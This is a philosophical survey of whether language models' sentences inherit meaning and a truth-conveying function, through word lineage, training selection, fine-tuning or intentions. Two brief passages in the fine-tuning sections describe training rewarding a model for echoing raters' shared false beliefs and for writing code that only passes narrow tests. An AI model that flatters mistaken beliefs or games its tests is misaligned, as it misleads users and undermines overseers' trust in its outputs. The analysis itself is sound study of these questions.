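Her example of the raised hand, which is a vote or a request depending on its history, suggests how she could deal with this. An indicative sentence might likewise continue the practice of making statements or that of telling stories. "The king had three daughters" could open a history lesson or a fairy tale, and since its words and grammar are the same in both, they don't determine whether it is supposed to be true.

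## The view that a model's sentences inherit the functions of human words

When a chatbot tells a pupil that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it uses words and a sentence pattern that English speakers have passed on for generations. Some philosophers argue that this gives the chatbot's sentence the meaning it would have if a teacher wrote it, regardless of what happens inside the model. Grindrod bases his version on Millikan's theory of functions. Others argue only that a model's words refer to things, and they rely on theories of reference that don't mention functions.

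### Grindrod's argument from lineage

Grindrod asks whether language models use words meaningfully. He sets aside whether they are conscious or intelligent, and also which speech acts they perform, if any. His argument from Millikan's theory runs roughly as follows:

1. The question is about words and sentences, so theories of linguistic meaning should answer it, not theories of mental content.
2. On Millikan's theory of linguistic meaning, a token of a word or grammatical form gets its function from its lineage, and no mental state has to accompany it.
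3. A token continues a word's lineage if the function that kept the word in use helps to explain why the word appears again on this occasion.
4. In pre-training, a model becomes sensitive to the factors that led people to use words where they did, and this sensitivity guides what the model produces.
5. So a model's tokens continue the lineages of human words and have the same functions.

Grindrod concludes that the tokens are meaningful, but a conclusion about truth takes one more step. If the argument works for words, it should also work for the indicative mood, whose function is to give hearers true beliefs. A chatbot's statement would then be supposed to inform its reader even if nobody intended it to.

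Many philosophers have started instead from theories of mental content and asked whether a model's internal states meet the conditions those theories set. Grindrod thinks that pre-training alone cannot make them do so, because predicting text is a task about words and not about the world. He imagines a model that becomes very good at predicting a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. But he argues that producing a meaningful sentence may demand less than having a meaningful thought, because speakers, unlike thinkers, rely on a system of meanings that already exists. His example also shows that lineage matters, since the same training procedure could produce one model of English and another of the artificial language, and only the English model's words would have functions to inherit.

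The claim that models become sensitive to why people used words has some experimental support. Researchers have trained small programs, called probes, that use a model's internal numbers to detect parts of speech, grammatical relations and whether two expressions refer to the same thing, although the model's training text labels none of these. Grindrod infers that models pick up hidden factors behind the pattern of words, and that a word's function can be one of them. People write "Canberra" when they want readers to think of a certain city, so predicting where the name will appear requires some sensitivity to when people want that. He thinks this distinguishes a large model from one that predicts each word only from the previous word. However, the probes provide better evidence about grammar than about functions, because a probe can detect nouns without detecting what they are for.

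Grindrod admits that a word's function explains its use differently for humans than for models. The teacher writes "Canberra" because she wants pupils to think of the city and expects the name to have that effect. A model produces the name because of a vast analysis of how other people have used it. Grindrod suggests that models use words meaningfully, but in a non-human way. Millikan's definition seems to allow this, since a word's past successes must help explain the new token, but they needn't do so by way of the speaker's aims. Without such aims, though, the case for inheritance rests almost entirely on whether the model's output really reproduces the earlier uses.

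*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if Grindrod applied Millikan's theory correctly, this cannot justify attributing mental properties to models. But Grindrod does not try to justify that. In an article for World Philosophy Day, Grindrod (2023) largely assumes that ChatGPT has no beliefs or intentions and asks whether it could still use words meaningfully.

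### Producers and consumers of names

Grindrod also applies a theory of names that the philosopher Gareth Evans published in 1982. According to Evans, each name has a naming practice, a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can recognise it, so they can add to this information. Consumers use the name by relying on information from others. (Millikan uses "producer" and "consumer" in a different sense.) Aristotle's friends were producers of the name "Aristotle", and everyone alive today is a consumer of it.

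On Grindrod's account, language models are only ever consumers of the names they use, never producers. They have stored a great deal of information about Aristotle, and they can rephrase it or add detail on request. Given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", some models could identify Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation, even without special training. Consumers use names in the fullest sense, but a naming practice cannot exist without producers. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, a condition that Grindrod drops.

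The description fits models that learn only from text. A model that also receives images might be able to recognise a building and report that its roof has collapsed, which is much closer to what producers do. Models that are only consumers can still make true statements, as people do about Aristotle, but their accuracy depends on others, and a model can pass on others' mistakes. Grindrod notes that consumers with enough influence can change a practice, as when a respected historian spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, and that a model could do the same.

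### The natural history of words

A model that learns only from text receives strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Some people therefore doubt that a model's word "apple" can refer to apples. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the strings come with histories that connect them to things. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1970s.

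In their main example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Luke then texts the sentence to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If "Peano" instead referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, he would have said something true about Gödel. Ants whose tracks happened to spell the same sentence would have said nothing, because they belong to no community that uses the name this way.

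Suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, its word "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community too. They think the model's seemingly ordinary conversation is some evidence that it belongs, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also argue that isolation from the world doesn't in itself prevent reference. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to converse through it, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano.

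Izzy has a human mind, though, so he may intend to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention of this kind, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that it could not. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention an alternative from Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which is that models don't belong to our speech communities, but their words still refer because models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

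In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag denies that a word's history is enough to fix its reference. He starts from Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ. The word "water" refers to H2O here and to XYZ there, even among people who know no chemistry. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the liquid that figured in each word's history. Ostertag accepts that this can explain why our word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but he argues that it can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Whenever people have used the word in the presence of water, oxygen has been present too, since every water molecule contains it. He argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite something that differs between the two cases,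 and here the history is the same.

Ostertag considers several repairs. One is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. But a chemist who asks a colleague for more warm water uses the word less strictly than one whose experiment depends on the exact mix of isotopes. A theory that relies only on history cannot explain how the rest of us defer to the right uses. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have the relevant intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

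His objection is a serious problem for the idea that causal history alone fixes reference. Millikan's theory is better equipped to answer it, because it counts only the parts of a word's history that explain why people kept using it. People who asked for water received something they could drink or wash with. Oxygen was present too, but it doesn't explain why the requests succeeded, since oxygen by itself would not have helped them. If functions can pick out water in this way, Grindrod's argument can meet the objection better than Mandelkern and Linzen's. These successes also took place among people before language models existed, so a model would not have to repeat them to inherit the resulting function.

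Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument from history applies at best to names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". "Democracy" and "love" don't trace back to an object that somebody once pointed at. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and a model doesn't seem to be anywhere in the relevant sense. They add that models process text in pieces that may not be words and may have no history of use. For example, the program that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

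The point about scope counts against an argument that deals only with names, but less against Millikan, who also assigns functions to greetings and grammatical moods. On her theory, a model's "here" might have the function of directing readers to the speaker's location but be unable to perform it, just as a broken can opener still has the function of opening cans. The objection about pieces of words seems weaker, since printers once set type letter by letter and still printed words.

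More fundamentally, Baggio and Murphy deny that words refer at all. They hold that people refer, by using words with certain intentions. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' tracks give a reader the same kind of data, and they differ in what the reader's mind does with them. Baggio and Murphy think that a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences would obviously have no philosophical interest, however fluent it became. Someone who thinks models inherit functions from human words can agree, since accidental trails would have no functions to pass on. The two sides disagree about whether a real history of use changes anything, and the example doesn't settle that.

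Baggio and Murphy nonetheless want to call a model's statements true or false. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, a false claim about where Peano taught would be false only under some reader's interpretation. They suggest that a model's text can be about Peano, in that it has the same subject matter as the same text written by a person, without the model or its words referring to him.

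### Chains of communication and rules of grammar

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), fills in the step that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. He starts from Kripke's picture of names, in which somebody fixes what a name refers to, for example by naming a baby, and other people pick the name up and pass it on. Koch imagines Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. If Martha asks whether Obama is still alive, her question is about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

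Kripke adds that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not continued the chain. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and so cannot meet this condition. But he argues that the intention matters only because it ensures continuity between old and new uses of a name. He says a model's design ensures this continuity instead, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do. He concludes that names in a model's output refer to what they refer to in those texts, but leaves aside whether the model itself refers to anyone.

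Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), doubts that models use words just as people do, because models learn by building numerical descriptions of where words occur, and people do not appear to learn this way. People also use words to describe a red beach ball in front of them, or to apologise, and a model may be unable to do either. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to achieve, not how models achieve it. He also points out that a person who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name. This seems a good answer for names, since Kripke's theory never required speakers to recognise what they talk about.

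*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a different objection, that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, a researcher counting how often "and" occurs in books by Immanuel Kant and A. J. Ayer would get the same number whether or not either of them had asserted anything. The essay concludes that models do not join chains of communication and traces the meaning of their output to their designers' intentions.

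The comparison with counting understates what models do. Counting "and" yields a number, whereas a model produces new sentences and places names in them according to how people have used those names. But the essay does expose an assumption in Koch's argument. Training tends to make a model use names where people use them, which preserves reference only if where a name occurs closely reflects whom it refers to. It probably does for Napoleon. For a name that hundreds of people share, a model might combine facts about several of them into one biography, and there may be no fact about whom the name refers to. Green discusses a similar case, in which the training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis. He thinks the name is then simply ambiguous, as it can be among human speakers.

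Green agrees with Koch's conclusion but thinks it can be reached more directly. He uses a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In a phatic act, as Green defines it, a speaker utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. In a locutionary act, the speaker also knows what the words mean. In an illocutionary act, such as an assertion, the speaker is committed to what they say. For example, Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it consists of a noun and a verb but not that it means "the dog barks". "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs, and he could say something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that settled into the same letters would contain no words, because grammar played no part in forming the letters.

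Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's, this argument also covers words such as "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by naming something.

Koch replies that Austin's phatic acts already require an intention to speak a particular language. He also gives a counterexample. Suppose that Koch, whose grammar is excellent, makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and somebody happens to have that name. He has not referred to that person, so sensitivity to grammar isn't enough for reference. The counterexample is convincing. Nothing connects Koch's use of the name with anyone else's, whereas Green's Swahili words come from Swahili speakers, so Green's argument seems to need the history of words as well as their grammar. It strengthens the case from lineage by extending it to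 more kinds of words, but doesn't replace it.

### From inherited meaning to the function of conveying truths

If one of these arguments succeeds, a chatbot's sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true and its sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, whether or not anybody reads them. A sentence needs meaning to have the truth-directed function, since a meaningless sentence cannot convey a truth. But a sentence in a novel can be meaningful and false without failing to serve its purpose. If the novel begins "Canberra had been empty for a year", the name still refers to the real city, though nobody has offered the sentence as true.

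Green makes a similar point about actors, who can say on stage that a dog barks, and understand the sentence, without committing themselves to the claim. He takes no position on whether models can make such commitments. Baggio and Murphy compare an AI-written summary of research on electrons with a character in a science fiction novel who talks about electrons. We check the summary against the actual world, but we can judge the character's claims only by the world of the novel. Since "electron" has the same history in both cases, that history cannot explain the difference.

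Lineage might still account for it if whole patterns of talk have lineages too, as the raised hand does in Millikan's example. The training text contains answers to questions and encyclopedia entries as well as novels, advertisements and lies. When a pupil asks for the capital of Australia, the model's reply probably depends far more on earlier answers and reference works than on fiction. If those answers and reference works had named another city, the model would probably name that city too. When the pupil asks for a fairy tale, the reply depends mainly on earlier fairy tales. A defender of inheritance can therefore say that the answer continues the practice of informing people, while the tale continues the practice of telling stories. The pupil continues the hearer's part of both practices by believing the answer and enjoying the tale.

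This seems the most promising way to argue from inherited meaning to an inherited function of conveying truths. But Graham thinks that function belongs to acts of asserting. If so, this approach would not be enough, because none of these arguments is meant to show that anyone or anything asserts a chatbot's answer.

The extension also faces a problem about feedback. Answering questions has continued to inform people partly because hearers react to false statements. Pre-training provides no similar feedback, since its measure of error does not depend on truth. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that inheriting a causal link to human language might not be enough even for reference, unless the model has also acquired its own functions involving the world, through learning or selection. Their doubt applies more strongly to the function of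 conveying truths, because people can keep using a name to refer to the same city even when most of what they say about it is false.

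## The view that a model has only the functions its own training selected

Apart from the history of its words, a language model has its own training history, in which developers start with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjust them to improve the model's score on some measure. Some philosophers hold that this process determines what the model's internal states are supposed to do, but they disagree about what that is. Some think training gives the states functions that concern only text, while others think parts of training, especially post-training, give some states the function of representing the world correctly.

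### What GPT-3 was for

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could have the concepts needed to understand English. He assumed that the functions of a system's parts depend on the function of the whole, and that a system has parts that carry information about something because the information helps the system do its job. So if we know what a system is for, we can infer, with some uncertainty, what its internal states represent.

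Butlin compares GPT-3 with an imagined medical chatbot that questions patients and recommends what to do. The chatbot succeeds only if its advice suits the patient's condition, so it would probably need a state that represents, say, a red patch of skin on the patient's calf. GPT-3 was trained to continue text. This requires information about which words it has received and which words tend to follow them, so on Butlin's account GPT-3 may represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

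One objection is that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of quiz questions correctly in one test without any supporting material. Butlin replies that GPT-3 need not represent any history to answer that Richard I was king of England before John. It could instead represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers this explanation partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

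He also argues that GPT-3 does not gain new proper functions when people use it for purposes other than continuing text. An artifact's proper function is the performance that guided its maker in producing or modifying it. A use that had no influence on the artifact's form gives it only an "expedient function". Propping a door open with an atlas, for example, gives the atlas an expedient function, which has no bearing on what its maps represent. Likewise, a pupil who consulted GPT-3 about Australia would be using it for a purpose that had not shaped it.

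The word "modifying" matters because developers have since modified language models a great deal. When a company trains a model further to answer questions correctly, it is modifying the model for that purpose. Butlin was already more hopeful about chatbots than about GPT-3, and thought they could share people's concepts by using human language. He, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues have since identified an internal pattern in newer models that tracks which tasks a model prefers. They think that preferences shaped by post-training and by a model's instructions guide much of its behaviour. These preferences suggest that "continuing text" no longer fully describes what training has shaped these systems to do, though preferring one task to another is not a truth-directed function.

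Butlin's argument is about states inside a model, so someone can accept it and still think that a model's sentences inherit functions from English. Grindrod accepts it for models that have only had pre-training.

### What predicting text rewards

The measure of error in pre-training shows why truth and prediction can come apart. Suppose that 70% of the passages that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. If a model gives Canberra the probability q and Sydney the probability 1 − q, its average error is:

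L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = 0.7. The model therefore does best by matching the proportions in the text. The table compares the errors for three possible predictions in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probability given to Canberra | Error if the writer says Canberra | Error if the writer says Sydney | Average error |
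|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

If 70% of the training passages that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, a model minimizes its average training loss on them by giving Canberra a probability of 0.7. A model that gave Canberra 0.99, as a confident geographer might, would have more than twice that loss. Even a model that gave each city 0.5 would have a lower loss than the 0.99 model. If the percentages were reversed, training would push the model towards Sydney in the same way.

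Real models also use the rest of the passage, so the writer's reliability matters. Suppose that half of the passages come from atlases, which always name Canberra, and half from careless essays, 60% of which name Sydney. Overall, 70% of passages still name Canberra and 30% Sydney. But a model that can tell atlases from essays can make a different prediction for each, and its average error can fall to about 0.34. Training would therefore reward the model both for recognising well-informed writers and for favouring Sydney whenever the writer seemed careless.

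In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that models represent the world, but they accept that pre-training puts no direct pressure on models to represent truth. They suggest that a model might still represent the world as a means of predicting text. This would be enough for a teleosemanticist, because a means can have a function too. A bee's dance is only a means of getting nectar into the hive, yet it is supposed to correspond to where the nectar is. Whether a model's state has a similar function depends on whether training kept it because it matched the facts or only because it matched what people write.

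In a standard example, toads have brain states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because toads that had them caught more flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the states represent flies or just small, dark, moving things. But flies clearly belong in the explanation of why selection favoured the states, because a toad that snapped at moving specks of dirt would have stayed hungry. In pre-training, by contrast, a model gains as much from correctly predicting a false sentence as a true one, and facts affect training only through their influence on what people wrote.

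*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a conclusion of this kind, arguing that the internal states of a model with only pre-training represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together). If so, the state that helps such a model write "Canberra" would be correct when it matched the pattern of words in the training text, even if that pattern came from people's mistakes. The state could have a function, and could even misrepresent, without having the function of representing which city is Australia's capital.

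### The language that refers to nothing

Grindrod argues that pre-training cannot give a model's states functions involving the world. His example is a model that predicts an artificial language in which nothing refers to anything, so its states cannot have acquired the function of representing what its text is about. An English model learns by the same procedure, so Grindrod concludes that this kind of learning could not give its states such a function either.

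The example shows that the training procedure isn't enough on its own, but on a historical theory of functions, what happened during training also matters. Imagine two dogs with the same ability to learn. One lives in a house where a bell rings before every meal, and the other in a house where bells ring at random. Only the first will acquire a state with the function of signaling food. English text, unlike the artificial text, contains patterns that exist because of how the world is, so the two models might acquire states with different functions.

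A defender of Grindrod can reply that the first dog gets fed, whereas the English model only predicts the next word. This is a good reply, but it repeats the point about toads and flies. The artificial language illustrates that point vividly but adds no separate reason to believe it.

### Testimony and selection

The most detailed argument on the other side comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Vectors are the lists of numbers with which a model represents pieces of text, and the problem is whether they can be about anything outside language without someone interpreting them. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for them to be so. The vectors must carry information about things in the world through suitable causal connections, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

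Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with cells in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges. The cells carry information about edges because edges usually cause them to respond, and natural selection kept them because this information was useful. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, and the cells respond although there is no edge. That response is a mistake because the cells' function is to detect edges.

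A text-only model has never encountered Canberra, but the people who wrote about it had been there, or had read or heard about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that testimony can supply the causal connection for models, as it often does for people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because others have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a model as a further link in this chain of communication. They also point out that the world affects how people put words together. For example, stories tend to mention events in the order they happened.

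The second condition is the main difficulty, because things carry a lot of information that they don't have the function of carrying. A doctor can learn about a heart's health from its thumping, but informing doctors isn't the heart's function. Similarly, a model's states could carry information about Australia that a researcher might extract, without having the function of carrying it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of tying functions to a model's history. If an untrained model happened to start with exactly the same parameters as a trained one, the two would give the same answers, but the untrained model's states would have no functions and would not refer to anything. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) suggests instead that adding enough suitable examples to a model's ordinary training text could have the same effect as fine-tuning with human ratings, and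 concludes that the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. That is sensible if we want to know what a model can do. However, no test of the finished model could settle what its states are supposed to do, so a teleosemanticist must also know how it was made.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to natural selection to satisfy teleosemantic theories. Parameter settings that reduce a model's error tend to remain, much as traits that help animals survive do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while the training program changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. In both cases there is a standard by which a state can do its job well or badly.

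Another difference, which might matter more, is that training usually changes a single model step by step, so there is no population of rival models. In natural selection, animals with different traits live at the same time and some leave more offspring. Garson and Papineau's theory requires some members of a population to last longer than others, so it is hard to apply to training unless the population consists of parts of one model. Theories on which learning can create functions are easier to apply, because a dog that learns a trick is also a single individual that changes over time.

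If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, training gives a model's states functions of some kind. But they say the function of an arrangement of a model's numbers depends on how it helped reduce the error, and in pre-training the error measures only how well the model predicts text. Their argument from selection is therefore compatible with Butlin's conclusion about GPT-3. They need the further claim that representing the facts helped reduce the error to show that any of these functions is truth-directed.

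They also reply to people who say that models can't represent the world because developers don't train them to do so. They argue that the same reasoning would cast doubt on whether people can represent the world, since natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not true belief. Yet people do have beliefs about the world. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a state can represent only what the measure of success explicitly includes. But people and models still differ, because someone who shared the common opinion that a poisonous berry was safe could die of it, while a model isn't penalised in pre-training for predicting a common falsehood.

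### Board games

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model's states functions that concern more than text. Their best case is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", from the game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. The model received no description of the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. Probes could then classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

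As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful probe might compute the board position from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. The researchers therefore changed the model's internal activity to correspond to a different position, and its predictions changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the model uses the information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. All of them learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar.

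These states are good candidates for a truth-directed function. If a state marked a square as black when it was white, the model would tend to predict illegal moves. The training games contained only legal moves, so the model's error would rise and training would alter the state. So training kept these states because they matched the board. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, but narrow rules that start from the board position still depend on the model representing that position correctly.

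This result is harder to extend to ordinary writing. If the players in the training games had often misremembered the same corner of the board and made illegal moves as a result, training would have favoured states that matched the board as the players remembered it. Passages that name Sydney as the capital of Australia create the same problem. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, because they allow some sequences of moves and forbid others. The position on the board follows from the moves and the rules, so it is arguably a fact about the text, whereas no grammar implies that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

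Still, some ordinary text may resemble the Othello games more than the passages about Canberra do. People seldom get 7 + 5 wrong, and when they do, their answers vary, so the correct answer is the best guide to what they will write. The locations of towns may be similar. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that the internal activity of Llama-2, a text-only model, contained a rough map of where places are. A town's location affects what people write about its weather, its roads and its distance from other towns. Tracking the real location may be the simplest way to predict all of this, even if individual writers make mistakes.

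Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a resemblance between a model's states and the world proves little by itself, because almost any two sets of things resemble each other in some way. Those states would have a truth-directed function only if training kept them because they were accurate. That seems plausible where facts influence text in many ways and people's mistakes don't form a pattern, but much less plausible where many people repeat the same mistake.

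They also discuss tasks that a model learns during a conversation. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical computer codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red. GPT-3 could then give good codes for other colour words. Its answers were right or wrong depending on facts about colours, but the numbers set by its training didn't change, so nothing in the conversation selected any of them. GPT-3 might still have had a function here, as in Millikan's example of the chameleon. If training had given it the general function of doing whatever task the examples set, these examples would temporarily give it the more specific function of finding colour codes. Whether it had that function therefore depends again on what training selected.

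### What changes in post-training

Post-training is a more direct possible source of truth-directed functions, because developers can reward a model for being right. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) criticise what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that because developers trained a model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. They argue that later training optimises models for other things, and that the aim of training doesn't fully describe what a trained system can do. For example, a model might learn to translate although nobody trained it to do so. On a historical theory, though, an ability that appears as a by-product isn't yet a function. It could become one if later training kept it because it was useful.

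*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pre-training, but with more specialised data and sometimes with people deciding which continuation counts as correct. On this view, a model learns to predict pieces of text throughout. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) disagrees. It argues that pre-training changes a model according to how probable a word is given the words before it, whereas training on people's ratings tends to remove inappropriate answers because of what they mean. A model trained on such ratings can therefore have the task of giving true answers.

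The Canberra case supports the second view. Suppose developers collect example answers for fine-tuning and remove false ones, so that 99% of the remaining answers say Canberra. The formula for the error stays the same, but the best prediction is now 0.99, with an average error of about 0.06. The training program still only matches proportions in text. But the text has those proportions partly because Canberra is the capital and the developers removed answers that said otherwise, so truth now helps to explain the model's numbers.

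The developers' choices also affect what the model is for. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a model represents a class of appropriate writing that its makers construct, and does not represent the world directly. This class will depend on the facts, within the limits of what the makers know, if they count only true answers as appropriate, and less so if they also count comforting or diplomatic ones. Developers commonly ask raters to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and an answer can be one of these without being the others.

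Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning. When training rewards accurate answers, they say, the internal states that help produce them survive because of the information they carry, which gives those states the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model understands language or has any conception of truth, and they allow that its states may represent features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept. So a state might have a truth-directed function even if we can't say in a simple sentence what would make it true.

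### If raters reward what they believe

Human raters can compare an answer only with what they believe or can find out, not directly with the world. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Canberra" as a mistake. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings, not towards the world.

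The strength of this argument depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they rate answers to 100 questions and share the same false beliefs about 10 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win approval on 90 questions, while one that always said what the raters believed would win approval on all 100. If the model can learn to predict the raters' mistakes, training will favour the second strategy, and the states that survive would be those that track the raters' opinions.

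Suppose each rater is wrong about 10 questions in 100, but different raters are wrong about different questions and nobody can predict which. The true answer to any question would be approved 90% of the time, and no false answer would be approved more than 10% of the time, so no strategy would earn more approval than telling the truth. The raters' beliefs would still be the immediate cause of every reward, but the truth would explain which answers they tended to approve. Real raters probably make both individual mistakes like these and mistakes they share. Human ratings may therefore give a model a truth-directed function on subjects where raters are well informed, and the function of agreeing with people where they share a prejudice or a popular error.

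The objection can also apply too broadly. A geography teacher marks her pupils' work according to what she believes, yet the pupils form beliefs about Australia and not just about her opinions. This may be partly because they go on to use these beliefs. They look at maps, travel and talk to other people, and they run into trouble if the teacher was wrong. A model trained only on ratings has no such later encounters with the facts. Its developers might, if customers complain about false answers and the company retrains the model, but this correction would be slow and patchy.

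Automatic checks depend less on anyone's opinion. If a model has to multiply 17 by 23, a program can reward it for answering 391 even if every rater would have guessed something else. But a program that tests a model's code on three cases will also reward code that works only in those cases, so the model might acquire the function of passing tests instead of writing correct code. A broader test reduces this problem without requiring people to know the answers in advance.

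Coelho Mollo and Millière consider some recent robots an even clearer case. Developers train the models that control these robots on combinations of images, language, and each robot's bodily states and movements. At least some internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that have the right results. If a state misrepresents where a cup is, the robot's hand will miss the cup, whatever anyone believes about its location. But a language model doesn't acquire new functions merely by passing commands to a separately built robot.

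### Whether a late stage of training can matter

Grindrod has a different objection to relying on fine-tuning, which is that it is not why today's models are so impressive. GPT-3 produced fluent text before any fine-tuning, and he quotes Lederman and Mahowald as saying that models without human ratings also "produce apparently meaningful text". If pre-training accounts for most of what a model can do, it seems odd to say that a short final stage gives its states their meaning.

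The objection that fine-tuning is only a small part of training has become less true. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do since they first wrote. But the objection would be weak even if fine-tuning were still a small part of training, because a late stage of selection can give a structure a new function without explaining most of how the structure came about. A penguin's flipper, for example, still owes most of its structure to the wing it evolved from, but its function is now swimming.

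Grindrod's objection works better against the claim that a model's words mean nothing until fine-tuning begins. It would be strange if "Canberra" referred to nothing in a model's output until the model was fine-tuned to be more polite, and then referred to a city. But the model's words could have their usual meanings before fine-tuning, as a novelist's words do, and fine-tuning could still give the model the new function of telling the truth.

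It is harder to say how far the effects of fine-tuning reach. A model may have learned the population of a small town from its training text, though no example, rater or automatic check used in fine-tuning ever covers that fact. Fine-tuning might leave the state that carries this information unchanged because nothing tested it, in which case the state's accuracy doesn't explain why it survived.

Millikan's idea of a relational function offers a possible answer to this problem. Fine-tuning might select a general mechanism that draws on whatever accurate information the model has when someone asks a factual question. The model's use of the town's population could then have a truth-directed function even though no one had ever tested that fact, just as a chameleon's skin can have the function of matching a leaf that no chameleon has sat on before. This requires the model to have such a mechanism,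 and not just many separate habits that raters happened to like. A description of the model's training can't show whether it has one, because that depends on what happens inside the trained model.

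## The view that intentions, and not lineage, give words their functions

A teacher who writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" on a worksheet wants her pupils to know which city is the capital. Some philosophers think that words mean something, or are supposed to convey a truth, only if somebody has suitable intentions for them, but they disagree about what this implies for language models. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning because the chatbot lacks suitable intentions. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler argues that its sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true answers. If either view is right, a model's sentences don't acquire a truth-directed function merely because the model continues the human use of words.

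### Which bat is in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an example of ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean one. On that reading, what she said is true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her audience had good reason to understand it differently.

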